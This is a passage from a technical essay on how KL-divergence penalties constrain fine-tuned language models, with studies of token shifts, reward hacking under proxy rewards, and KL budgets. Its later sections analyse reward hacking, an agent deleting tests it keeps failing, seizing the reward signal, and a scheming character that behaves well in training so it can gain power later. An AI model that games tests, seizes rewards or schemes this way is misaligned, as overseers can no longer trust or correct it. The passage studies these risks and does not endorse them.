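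These shares also count positions without measuring how much each one adds to the divergence. A shifted token has a base probability of at most 25%, so a fine-tuned model that always writes it adds at least 1.39 nats at that position. Each unshifted position adds less, but there are many more of them. If the base model gives its first choice 80% and the fine-tuned model raises that to 100%, the position adds 0.22 nats. In an answer of 100 tokens, 78 such positions would add 17.4 nats, while seven shifted positions with 2 nats each would add 14.

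Two later studies report the same shares for other kinds of training. *ADEPT* (2025) covers continued pretraining on specialist text. *The Imitation Game* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) covers models trained with supervised fine-tuning or GRPO on reasoning exercises made from programming problems.

| Training | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat tuning of Llama-2-7B | 77.7% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
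| Continued pretraining, tested on MMLU exam questions | 75.6% | 18.8% | 5.6% |
| Continued pretraining on mathematics | 85.5% | 10.2% | 4.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on reasoning exercises | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% |
| GRPO on reasoning exercises | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.2% |

Continued pretraining is not meant to produce an assistant, but it shifts about as many tokens as chat tuning does. A shift in around 5% of tokens is therefore not a sign of a new character.

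The two methods in *The Imitation Game* also shifted different words. Supervised fine-tuning mostly promoted words from the exercises' phrasing, such as "requested", "allowed" and "grid", while the few words that GRPO shifted were closer to the calculation, such as "count", "sum" and "determined". GRPO also improved accuracy more. On the exercises' own benchmark, it raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 41.2% to 52.2%, while supervised fine-tuning raised it to 44.5%. At least one of the starting models had already been fine-tuned, so these shares do not all describe a change from a base model.

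Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, started from a base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, and measured KL as well as ranks. They trained versions of it on mathematics problems, some by reinforcement learning and others by imitating a larger model's solutions. One version trained by imitation had a KL from the base model of 0.372 on mathematics problems and 0.283 on IFEval, a test of following instructions. The corresponding values for the reinforcement learning version were 0.084 and 0.019.

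The researchers also asked for a resignation email with its title in double angle brackets. The supervised model's response contained 158 shifted tokens, including "Hmm" and many repetitions of "Wait", because it deliberated at length over the email. The other model's response contained 14, including the bracket. Part of this difference comes from the length of the supervised model's response. Besides thinking aloud, which may be a matter of style, the supervised versions followed instructions worse. Their accuracy on IFEval was about 42%, compared with 69% for the base model and 70% after reinforcement learning.

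### The first few tokens

In the chat models that Lin and colleagues tested, KL divergence from the base model was highest at the start of a response and fell as the response went on. After about five tokens, the chat model's token ranked on average among the base model's five most likely tokens.

The same pattern appears with harmful requests. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) paired each of 330 harmful requests with a harmful answer from a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. They then computed the KL between the base and fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B at each token of these answers. It was much higher over the first few tokens than later, so once a harmful answer is under way, the fine-tuned model predicts its next words much as the base model does. Because neither version wrote the answers, the per-token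 values do not add up to the sequence-level KL, which uses text from the fine-tuned model.

Selecting a character would produce a falling curve like this one, as in the pirate example. The curve could also fall because text becomes easier to predict as a response goes on, which leaves two models less room to differ.

In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tested how much of the difference between a base model and its chat version a shallow change can reproduce. They trained a correction to only the last layer of a Llama-2 base model so that the model would imitate the chat version's predictions. The last layer turns the model's internal state into a score for each possible token, so the correction can make some tokens more likely in some internal states, but it cannot change how the model computes those states from the text.

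The correction brought the KL from the chat model close to zero for roughly the first ten tokens, but much of it remained at later positions. On average, the corrected models achieved 58% of the chat models' gain on school mathematics and 78% of their gain on truthfulness. They achieved the whole gain on safety, with the share of harmful responses to a set of dangerous requests falling from 66% to zero for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 80% to zero for the 13-billion-parameter model.

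On one mathematics problem, the model with the shallow correction laid out a bakery bill step by step, like the chat model, but added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894. The chat model wrote 6 instead of 8 as the first digit and got the correct total, $694. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) also accepts that much of what chat tuning changes is superficial, but argues that this may not be true of reasoning abilities.

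"Superficial" here means that a simple change to the network is enough to produce the behaviour, not that the behaviour is unimportant. Refusing dangerous requests is among the most important traits of an assistant, and a correction to one layer reproduced it completely on these tests.

### Sparse changes under reinforcement learning

*Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of individual token positions. It examines two models trained from the base model Qwen2.5-32B by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. One was trained with DAPO, which has no KL penalty, and the other, SimpleRL, with GRPO under tighter constraints. Each trained model answered every problem from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, 32 times. At every position in these answers, the researchers compared the trained model's next-token distribution with the base model's.

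They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead of KL. With m for the average of the two distributions, it is

JS(π, π₀) = ½ KL(π ‖ m) + ½ KL(π₀ ‖ m)

They give three reasons for this choice. The divergence is the same in both directions. It cannot exceed log 2, or 0.693 nats, so a few extreme positions cannot dominate an average. It stays finite when one model gives a token zero probability, which happened here because they kept only each distribution's most probable tokens, as the models do when generating text.

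Because the Jensen–Shannon divergence has an upper limit, it shows how many positions changed but not how much each one contributes to the total KL. If the trained model always writes a token that had a base probability of 1%, the KL is 4.6 nats and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.665. If the base probability was one in a million, the KL is 13.8 nats, but the Jensen–Shannon divergence is only 0.693.

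Under DAPO, more than 83% of positions had a divergence near zero, and under SimpleRL more than 98% did. One reason is that much of a mathematical solution is predictable. At most low-divergence positions, the next token was nearly certain, and many of these tokens were numerals and operators. The average divergence was highest at the beginning of a response, where a model chooses its approach, and rose slightly at the end, where it formats the answer and stops.

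Supervised fine-tuning of the same base model changed many more positions, spread throughout the response, so sparse change is not a general feature of fine-tuning.

Even where the two models' predictions clearly differed, the trained model rarely introduced a word that the base model was very unlikely to produce. Its top-ranked word was among the base model's top three at over 80% of these positions for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL. Only about 5% of the DAPO model's top-ranked words at these positions had a probability below 1% under the base model, and almost none of the SimpleRL model's did.

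Meng and colleagues then tested whether these few positions account for the gain in ability. In one experiment, the base model wrote the solution, but the trained model supplied the next token wherever the two distributions differed by more than a threshold, and the base model continued from there. In the reverse experiment, the trained model wrote the solution and the base model supplied the tokens where the two disagreed. The researchers also limited the number of swaps to see how accuracy changed as more were allowed.

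| Swap (AIME 2024) | Tokens changed per response | Share of response | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL tokens into base model's text | 38 | 3.9% | 8.2% | over 25% |
| Base tokens into SimpleRL's text | 29 | 5% | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| DAPO tokens into base model's text | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% | over 44% |
| Base tokens into DAPO's text | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

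Swapping a few dozen tokens was enough to give the base model SimpleRL's accuracy or to undo the gain. Accuracy changed gradually with the number of swaps, so no single token was decisive. The procedure consulted the trained model at every position, and that model chose each correction after reading the text so far, so the results do not show that someone could write down 38 corrections in advance.

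A reader would consider many of the swapped words interchangeable. But a word that looks like a neutral connective may change how the model solves the problem, so a list of shifted words is not enough to tell which changes are only style. The experiment was about mathematical ability, and nobody has shown that changes of character are equally sparse.

The researchers also tried giving some positions more weight during training. Favoring the tokens whose probabilities were changing most raised average accuracy from 42.5% to 45.1%, but favoring those changing least raised it almost as much, to 44.9%. Evidently, the positions that matter in a finished model are not the only useful ones to train on.

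### Large KL without a change of character

In the swapping experiments, a few changes had large effects. Other changes can add many nats of KL divergence without changing a character's goals or how it treats people.

Sharper sampling is the clearest case because it needs no training. A model's temperature controls how strongly it favours probable tokens when it generates text. If a model gives three words probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% at some position, halving the normal temperature changes these to 66%, 24% and 11%, for a KL of 0.057 nats from the same model at normal temperature. If the model always takes the most probable word, the KL is 0.693 nats. Over 200 such positions, the totals are 11.4 and 139 nats. The network is identical in all three cases, and every position counts as unshifted under the method of Lin and colleagues.

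Fine-tuning can have a similar effect. G. and Lindsey, for example, found tuned models that were unusually certain of their own replies. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) suggests that a few words can cause much of this narrowing. When a small fine-tuned model supplied some stylistic tokens, such as "Sure", the continuations of a 70-billion-parameter base model became about as narrow as those of fine-tuned models.

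Sharper sampling is harmless only if the model already writes as one character. If 60% of its replies open kindly and 40% rudely, always choosing the most probable opening removes the rude character.

A fixed greeting, a new answer format or a different language can also add KL without changing what the character would advise. If fine-tuning only conditions the base model on such a feature, the KL is again −log of the feature's probability under the base model. The probabilities in this table are invented but not extreme.

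| New feature of every reply | Base probability | KL |
|---|---|---|
| A numbered list instead of paragraphs | 1 in 20 | 3.0 nats |
| A particular greeting | 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 nats |
| Finnish, in answer to English questions | 1 in 100,000 | 11.5 nats |

Switching to Finnish would by itself add more divergence than selecting a malicious character with a prior weight of one in a thousand, which can add at most 6.9 nats.

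### KL at a single position

Some studies measure KL at only one token, which takes a single pass through each model per prompt. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025), for instance, compares fine-tuned versions of LLaMA-3-8B with the original at the first predicted token. It keeps only the fine-tuned model's ten highest-scoring tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to one, which can hide a large change. If the fine-tuned model gave nearly all its probability to those ten tokens, and the base model gave them only 1% in total but in the same proportions, the rescaled KL would be zero, while the KL over the whole vocabulary would be about 4.6 nats.

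Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that the choice of position matters too. They fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B in a game where it had to keep a password secret. Their own method trained the model to make its worst failures easier to forecast, and they compared it with supervised fine-tuning that directly lowered the chance of a leak. They then measured how far each method had moved the model on ordinary user prompts.

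By default, Qwen3 starts its output with a marker that opens a thinking block, where it reasons before replying. The original model writes this marker with probability 0.999. If a user turns thinking off, the first token is part of the reply.

| Where the KL was measured | Forecastability training | Supervised fine-tuning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generated token, thinking on | 0.0064 | 0.95 | 149 |
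| First token of the reply, thinking off | 1.35 | 2.44 | 1.8 |

The original model almost always starts its response by opening a thinking block, so the KL at the first generated token largely reflects whether the fine-tuned model still does this. That figure alone would suggest that supervised fine-tuning had changed the model over a hundred times more.

The supervised models, which had the larger figure, also had a real fault. With thinking on, they answered 0 to 9 of 16 test prompts normally, depending on the run. Their most common failure was to stop after reasoning without replying. The models from the other method answered 14 to 16 normally. This test does not show what a KL of 1.35 means for replies with thinking off.

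The choice of token position can reverse a ranking. Schwarzer and Niekum also developed a gentler version of their training, which they ran on the password game and on toxic user prompts. At the first generated token, the password-game models had a KL of 0.00046 and the toxic-prompt models had 0.00004. At the first token of the reply, the password-game models had 0.025 and the toxic-prompt models had about twice as much, 0.052. However, each group had its own test prompts.

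A KL penalty at an uninformative position gives little protection. In one study's first runs on toxic prompts, the penalty applied to the first generated token, and the models' replies collapsed under both training methods. In later runs, the penalty applied to the first token of the reply itself, there were further limits on how the model could change, and the models still answered normally.

### A greeting and a decision

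Suppose a company fine-tunes a model to answer questions from engineers at a chemical plant, and the training changes two things. Every reply now begins with "Good day!", and when an engineer asks what to do about a failed safety test, the model usually advises hiding the result, whereas the base model usually advises reporting it.

| Token | Base probability | Fine-tuned probability | KL at that position |
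|---|---|---|---|
| "Good" | 2% | 100% | 3.91 nats |
| "day" | 10% | 100% | 2.30 nats |
| "!" | 50% | 100% | 0.69 nats |
| "hide" rather than "report" | 5% | 95% | 2.65 nats |

In a reply to a question about a failed test, the greeting adds 6.91 nats of divergence and the advice adds 2.65, so the greeting accounts for 72% of the total. The word "Good" adds more than any other word.

Averaging over prompts makes the decision even harder to see. If one question in a hundred concerns a failed test, the average KL is 6.93 nats. A model with the same greeting and honest advice would have 6.91. A model that gave the dishonest advice without the greeting would have only 0.03, and someone ranking the three by KL would conclude that it had barely changed.

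In this example, one can remove the greeting's share of the divergence by starting both models' replies with "Good day!" and measuring only what follows. With a real assistant, someone would have to decide which of hundreds of terms are style, and the opening words are especially hard to classify. After "Good day!", a base model predicts text typical of a more courteous writer for the rest of the reply, so the greeting also helps to select a character. Excluding it as style would omit part of the divergence required to reach that character.

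## How a small KL can permit a large change in outcomes

In the chemical-plant example, a KL divergence of 2.65 nats was enough to turn mostly honest advice into mostly dishonest advice. A KL budget of a few nats allows much larger changes than that, and a short calculation gives the exact limit.

### What a budget allows

Sort all possible responses into two groups, those that show some behaviour and those that do not. Let q be the probability of the behaviour under the reference model and p its probability under the fine-tuned model. As with successes and failures earlier, the KL splits into a part for the change from q to p and parts for changes within the two groups. The parts within the groups are never negative, so

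KL(π ‖ π₀) ≥ p · log( p/q ) + (1 − p) · log( (1 − p)/(1 − q) )

The two sides are equal if fine-tuning doesn't change the proportions within each group. The right side is therefore the lowest KL at which the behaviour's probability can go from q to p. At p = 1 it equals log(1/q), which is the KL from conditioning the reference model on the behaviour occurring. Setting this to 10 nats gives q = e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. A KL of 10 nats per episode, where an episode is one complete response, conversation or task, is therefore enough to make a behaviour certain if the reference model shows it in at least about 1 in 22,000 episodes.

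Rarer behaviours cannot become certain on this budget, but they can become common. The table gives the highest probability that a behaviour can reach.

| Probability under the reference model | Budget of 1 nat | Budget of 10 nats | Budget of 20 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 22% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in a million | 9.5% | 76% | 100% |
| 1 in a billion | 5.9% | 52% | 97% |
| 1 in a trillion | 4.3% | 39% | 74% |

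The percentages fall slowly because the limit on p is roughly the budget divided by log(1/q), which grows very slowly as q shrinks. Every model within a 10-nat budget is guaranteed to show a behaviour less than 1% of the time only if the reference model gives that behaviour a probability below about 10⁻⁴³⁷.

These are the worst cases, and a model reaches them only if the reward favours the behaviour strongly enough. The possible increase also depends on the optimisation method. Best-of-n sampling can raise the probability of a behaviour at most n-fold, since at least one of the n samples has to show it. Choosing the best of 60,000 samples gives a KL of about 10 nats, but can raise a behaviour's probability from one in a trillion to at most one in 17 million. Reinforcement learning with the same KL could in principle raise it to 39%.

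### Actions and the situations they lead to

The two-outcome bound applies to the total KL over an episode, but developers often penalise the average KL per action. Over a long episode, a small average can add up to a large total. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a language model is one example. Suppose a controller moves a level up or down by one unit at each step, and the reference policy chooses each direction half the time. If the fine-tuned policy moves the level down 55% of the time, the KL is only 0.005 nats per step. After 1,000 steps, the total is 5 nats and the level has fallen by 100 units on average. Under the reference policy, a fall that large happens in fewer than one run in a thousand.

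A policy's occupancy measure describes where the policy goes. It gives the frequency of each combination of situation and action when the policy runs, usually with less weight on later steps. By the chain rule,

KL(occupancy measures) = KL(situations visited) + average KL(actions in those situations)

A penalty on actions leaves out the first term on the right.

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) tested how much this omission matters for reward hacking. They consider a proxy reward that correlates with the true reward in the situations the reference policy visits. They define reward hacking as optimising that proxy and getting a lower true reward than the reference policy gets.

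The experiments used five environments. In a traffic simulator, the policy drives a few autonomous cars among human drivers, with average speed as the proxy for short commutes. Optimising speed led the autonomous cars to block the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway moved freely while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. In a pandemic simulator, the policy sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy omits some political costs. In a small gridworld, a robot waters tomatoes, and the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear watered. A fourth environment is ordinary RLHF, with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward.

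The fifth environment simulates patients with type 1 diabetes. The policy gives them insulin, and the proxy weights the cost of insulin above the patients' health. One policy learned to give slightly less insulin than the reference policy. Its choices at each moment were close to the reference policy's, but the small reductions added up, and typical glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range.

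The next table gives each method's median true reward over five training runs, using its best penalty strength. Higher is better. Chi-squared divergence averages the ratio of the two probabilities instead of its logarithm, then subtracts one.

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | KL on occupancy | Chi-squared on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
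| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

On the glucose task, the KL penalty on actions prevented the disaster but gave no improvement over the reference policy. Policies trained with the occupancy penalties scored close to −43.4, the score from training on the true reward. On the traffic task, the two kinds of penalty gave similar results. In the pandemic simulator, no policy trained with a penalty came close to the −2.65 from training on the true reward.

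Penalising situations but not actions was less reliable. With chi-squared, it reached −10.68 in the pandemic simulator, better than either occupancy penalty in the table. In traffic it reached only −2.18, worse than a penalty on actions. Choosing the best penalty strength also required knowing the true reward, which developers usually don't know.

Chi-squared did better than KL partly because it penalises rare events much more. Making a one-in-22,000 event certain costs 10 nats of KL, but the chi-squared divergence is about 22,000. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a guarantee for it. If r is the correlation between the two rewards, and one measures gains in standard deviations under the reference policy, then

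gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) · [ gain in proxy − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) ]

With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a chi-squared divergence of 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.5. If the divergence is 4, the bound drops to −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen. Penalties on actions alone provably cannot give a comparable guarantee. For any standard divergence, however it is scaled, there is an environment where some policy improves the penalised objective but lowers the true reward.

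In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) consider the guarantee weak against the worst true reward that the correlation allows. They derive a tighter bound, which raises the 0.5 in the example to 0.8, and train the policy against that worst reward. In five environments, their method gave better worst-case results than the earlier one. Neither guarantee covers a policy that enters situations the reference policy never visits.

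When a language model writes a single response, the context for each token is the prompt and the text so far, so the sequence-level KL already reflects how earlier tokens change the context for later ones. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore treat the two kinds of penalty as equivalent in ordinary RLHF. When an agent uses tools or holds a long conversation, the environment contributes text too. The probability of that text, given everything before it, is the same whichever model is acting, so it cancels out of the log-ratio. The two-outcome bound still holds for the total KL over the whole task, but not for an average over tokens or for the KL of a single reply.

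### When no penalty strength works

Even a penalty on the situations a policy visits can fail if the intended behaviour is far from the reference. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested this in four gridworlds. In each, they prepared a safe policy that had stopped learning early, a hacking policy trained on the observed reward, and an intended policy trained on the true reward. They used the safe policy as the reference and checked whether any penalty strength would rank the intended policy above the other two.

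Suppose the observed rewards are 10 for the safe policy, 14 for the intended one and 30 for the hacking one, and their KL divergences from the safe policy are 0, 2 and 4. With a penalty strength of λ, the three policies score 10, 14 − 2λ and 30 − 4λ. The intended policy beats the safe one only if λ is below 2 and beats the hacking one only if λ is above 8, so no value of λ gives it the highest score.

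A suitable strength often existed, and the table gives the percentage of ten training runs in which one did. Opryshko's team used two methods to choose actions from each policy's estimates of how good they were. The softmax method makes an action more likely the higher its estimate, and the near-greedy method takes the highest-rated action except for a 5% chance of a random one.

| Choice of actions | Divergence | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
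|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | KL or root chi-squared | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Near-greedy | Root chi-squared | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| Near-greedy | KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

Every run failed in Rocks and Diamonds. Diamonds earn 1 point per step and rocks lose 1, but a switch makes each rock appear to earn 10. A penalty large enough to cancel that false reward also cancels the gain from collecting diamonds properly.

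The test compares three fixed policies without training any with the penalty. Some other policy might have scored higher on the penalised objective and still behaved acceptably. The test also requires the full intended policy to win, which is a higher standard than the improvement on the reference that Laidlaw and colleagues asked for. This may be why the two groups reached different conclusions about watering tomatoes. Opryshko and colleagues propose an alternative that screens each new experience before the agent learns from it, but this needs a starting set of experiences free of hacking.

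### Imitating a trusted person

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* considers a case where the designers want an agent to act like a person they trust, but the reference policy is only a model of that person. The model learns to imitate the person from demonstrations, and reinforcement learning then trains the agent with a limit on its KL from the model. The designers hope that an agent close to the model will also be close to the person.

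An agent can have a small KL from an imitator and still do things that the person being imitated never would. A Bayesian imitator keeps some probability on everything the demonstrations do not rule out, and in a new situation they rule out very little. Suppose the person would never delete a certain shared file, but the imitator gives this a 1% chance. The KL from the person to the imitator is only 0.01 nats, and this is the direction that imitation training keeps small. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has a KL of zero from the imitator but an infinite KL from the person, because it sometimes deletes the file.

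The next premise is that reinforcement learning can find and amplify these leftover probabilities. Raising an outcome's probability from 1% to certainty requires a KL divergence of only 4.6 nats, by the two-outcome bound.

The next step in the argument is that a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward can have a short description, because a program can specify a search for whatever earns the most reward without listing any actions. A Bayesian imitator that gives more prior weight to simple explanations should be especially unlikely to rule out simple behaviour in new situations. It may therefore give reward-maximising behaviour more probability than the record of the person it imitates would suggest. If the reward is imperfect, this may be the behaviour the designers most want to avoid, such as taking control of the reward signal.

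The paper proves a version of this for an idealised imitator, the mixture of all computable predictors that Hutter studies. The proof modifies each predictor in the mixture so that it makes the same predictions as before until some simple event that has never happened, and afterwards expects the agent to maximise reward. If the extra instructions take Δ bits, the modified predictor has at least 2⁻ᐩ of the original's weight, where the exponent is −Δ. Past data cannot change this ratio, because the two have made identical predictions so far. When the event finally happens, reward-maximising behaviour therefore has a weight of at least that size in the mixture, and the bound on selection cost gives

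KL ≤ Δ bits, or about 0.69 · Δ nats

Here Δ is the length of the descriptions of the reward, the event and how close to the maximum the agent gets, plus a small constant. If these total 100 bits, switching to near-optimal reward-seeking adds at most about 69 nats of KL divergence, however long the reward-seeking lasts. The agent can also copy the imitator until the event occurs, which adds no KL divergence.

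More demonstrations help very little. They leave fewer simple events that have never happened, but the complexity of the simplest remaining one grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit.

Nobody can build this imitator, and the bound is only useful if the descriptions are short. A reward that the agent reads from its observations and adds up is easy to describe. Describing a reward model by listing its billions of parameters would take billions of bits. A limit that large would allow almost anything, so it would not show that the switch requires only a small KL.

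For a pretrained language model, the worry does not depend on this theorem. Liars and bullies wrote some of its training text, as did careful professionals, so the model does not imitate one trusted person. A KL limit of 10 nats lets fine-tuning select any character with a prior weight of at least 1 in 22,000, including one that nobody would trust.

The paper still presents KL as better than some alternatives. If the reference gives an outcome zero probability, no policy with a finite KL from it can produce that outcome. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of outcomes. Limiting this distance instead is worse, because the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the reward, even if the reference is a perfect copy of the trusted person.

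### A teacher that says nothing

The agent that learned to stay silent, described in the section on KL budgets, came from an experiment that tested parts of this argument. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, the agent writes a teacher's lines in a conversation, and the base version of Mixtral writes the student's. A separate model rates how positive each student reply sounds, and that rating is the agent's reward. An empty student reply counts as neutral and scores 0.5 out of 1. If both sides say nothing, many of these rewards fit in a 256-token episode.

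A fixed penalty per token did not work well in early attempts. Once the agent found a high-reward strategy, the reward far outweighed the penalty, and a larger penalty kept the agent from learning at all. The researchers therefore built the fixed budget into the agent itself. They ran three experiments with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10, but left out one of the four because its agent had learned to get much less reward.

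GPT-3.5 Turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The table gives the share of comparisons that the agent with the larger budget won.

| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nats against the base model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against the base model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

With 20 nats of KL allowed, the agent could also switch from double to single line spacing, which made room for more rewards. Almost all of the KL from this switch came at the moment of the change.

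The researchers then doubled the length of the episode without raising the total KL budget, which halved the KL available per token. Silence stayed about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20. Behaviour was therefore at least as far from normal despite the lower KL per token, and the researchers advise people who fine-tune models to consider the total KL.

According to the paper, probably fewer than one in 22,000 teachers in real conversations would also stay silent when a student says things like "I didn't want to bother you." If that is right, the agent was more than 10 nats from the process that produced the training text, while staying within 10 nats of the model trained on it. This is a guess about the training text, but it fits the claim that an imitator overestimates the probability of simple behaviour.

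The experiment supports the premises about leftover probability, amplification and the appeal of simple behaviour. It did not test whether high-reward policies are usually simple. Silence is simple, and it happened to receive a high reward in this experiment. The harm was also mild, since the agent did nothing worse than ignore a student.

### Asking for help when unsure

The proposed remedy replaces the Bayesian imitator with a pessimistic one, which keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models assigns it. Suppose three models give "send the email" probabilities of 30%, 10% and 0%, and "wait" probabilities of 70%, 90% and 100%. The pessimistic imitator then sends the email with probability 0% and waits with probability 70%. With the remaining 30% probability, it asks the person what to do.

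If the set contains an accurate model of the person, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would. Any agent within 10 nats of the imitator is then also within 10 nats of the person and can never do something the person would never do. The paper describes this as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

The person has to be available to answer requests for help, although the theory predicts that these become rare over time. A tight limit could also keep a very capable agent from using good strategies that no person would think of. The main obstacle is that nobody knows how to compute such an imitator for realistic tasks. Several ordinary models could stand in for the plausible set, but the paper expresses reluctance to rely on them where a mistake could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that they cover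 all the important possibilities.

### Sentences and plans

In a 2025 forum discussion, one participant suggested a more hopeful view of staying close to a known-good base model. Game-playing systems of the 2010s often found solutions that nobody had intended, and language models seemed to do so less. In a familiar illustration of an unintended solution, someone asks a device to get their mother out of a burning building, and it blows up the building to throw her clear.

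The participant thought that changes in training algorithms might explain the difference. REINFORCE (1992) made actions more likely in proportion to the reward they earned. TRPO (2015) and PPO (2017) limited how much a single update could change the probabilities of actions, and GRPO (2024) added a penalty for KL divergence from a reference model. A model trained this way would rarely blow up a building unless similar strategies had already worked for it. However, TRPO and PPO measure each change relative to the previous model, not a known-good base model.

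Someone replied that the KL penalty works mostly at the level of sentences. It keeps a model from producing gibberish but does little to constrain long-term plans or preferences. A model could still write long, fluent paragraphs that lead naturally to cheating.

KL divergence counts the words that commit a model to a plan in the same way as any other words. If the base model proposes explosives once in a million answers, always proposing them adds 13.8 nats. With a penalty coefficient of 0.04, that lowers the training objective by 0.55, so fine-tuning still favors the change if it raises the reward by a full point. Once the first sentence has proposed explosives, the base model also assigns high probability to much of what follows, so continuing the plan adds little to the KL.

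The participant who raised the question accepted that limiting changes in outcomes would be better than limiting changes in actions. This would help in cases like the insulin example, but the two-outcome bound applies to outcomes too, so a KL of 10 nats can still make a disaster certain when its probability under the base model was one in 22,000.

A KL penalty limits rare outcomes less tightly than quantilisation, to which others have compared it. Quantilisation means choosing at random from the best-scoring fraction of what a reference policy would do. Choosing from the best 1 in 22,000 also has a KL of 10 nats, but it cannot make any outcome more than 22,000 times as likely. A disaster with a one-in-a-trillion chance under the reference policy would therefore still happen at most once in 45 million episodes.

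KL also doesn't measure the effects of the commands an agent runs on a computer, because the base model assigns probabilities only to their text. Commands that delete files are routine, so deleting the tests that the agent's program keeps failing may add less KL than an unusual greeting would.

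## Characters that behave alike in training but have different goals

Deleted tests show up in a model's text, but two characters can also write the same text for different reasons. One character might fix bugs because the user wants working code. Another might fix them just as well because it wants to be deployed for a purpose of its own and expects developers to deploy a model that does good work. The second is a training-gaming character, which behaves well in training because that serves some other goal.

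*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) calls such a model a schemer if it behaves this way to gain power later for itself or other AIs. Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25% if developers use standard methods to train a goal-directed model that is somewhat better than humans and understands its own situation. A low KL would be reassuring if KL measured how far a character is from the base model and the aligned character were nearer than the schemer.

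### When both write the same text

If every response to every training prompt has the same probability under both characters, then both have the same KL divergence from the base model on those prompts, and so does any mixture of them.

The KL also doesn't show how rare the gaming character was. Suppose the aligned character has a prior weight of 1% and the gaming character 0.01%. The selection bound for the gaming character alone is 9.2 nats. But the aligned character writes the same text, so the two weights add up to 1.01%, and the KL is at most 4.6 nats for either character.

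Conditioning on this behaviour multiplies both characters' weights by the same factor, so the odds between them stay at 100 to 1. If no other character behaves this way, the aligned character ends up with 99% of the weight and the gaming character with 1%. The gaming character is now about 99 times as likely as before training, because training has eliminated the characters that behave badly. Further training on prompts where the two write alike will not change the odds between them.

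### When the gaming character earns more

The two characters may not earn the same reward. If the tests for a coding task have a flaw, a character that cares only about its score can exploit it, while one that cares about the user may not. The effect on the odds follows from two earlier formulas, the mixture of characters and the reward-tilted optimum. Putting the first into the second gives

π\*(y) = (1/Z) · Σ_k w_k · p_k(y) · exp( r(y)/β )

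Adding up character k's term over all texts gives its weight after training:

w′_k = w_k · E_{y∼p_k}[ exp( r(y)/β ) ] / Z

Since Z is the same for every character, it cancels when one weight is divided by another. For the aligned character A and the gaming character G,

w′_A / w′_G = ( w_A / w_G ) · E_A[ exp(r/β) ] / E_G[ exp(r/β) ]

The posterior odds are the prior odds times the ratio of the two averages. Suppose the prior odds are 100 to 1 for the aligned character, and the gaming character always earns 0.5 more reward. The ratio is then exp(−0.5/β), so the posterior odds are 100 × exp(−0.5/β) to 1.

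| β | Factor in favour of the gaming character | Odds, aligned to gaming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 61 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 37 to 1 |
| 0.25 | 7.4 | 14 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 148 | about 2 to 3 |
| 0.04 | 268,000 | 1 to 2,700 |

Prior odds of 100 to 1 in favor of one character over another amount to 4.6 nats of evidence. If the other character earns 0.5 more reward, that gap provides 0.5/β nats in its favor, so the odds are even at a β of about 0.11. At β = 0.04, a common setting for verifiable rewards, the gap provides 12.5 nats, more than enough to outweigh the prior odds.

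The switch would barely change the logged KL. If the reference model contains only these two characters, changing the odds of the aligned character to the other from 100:1 to 2:3 adds at most 2.1 nats, and replacing the aligned character completely adds at most 4.6.

The formula can also favour the aligned character. If plotting takes time away from the gaming character's task and lowers its reward by 0.5, the odds at β = 0.1 rise to about 15,000 to 1.

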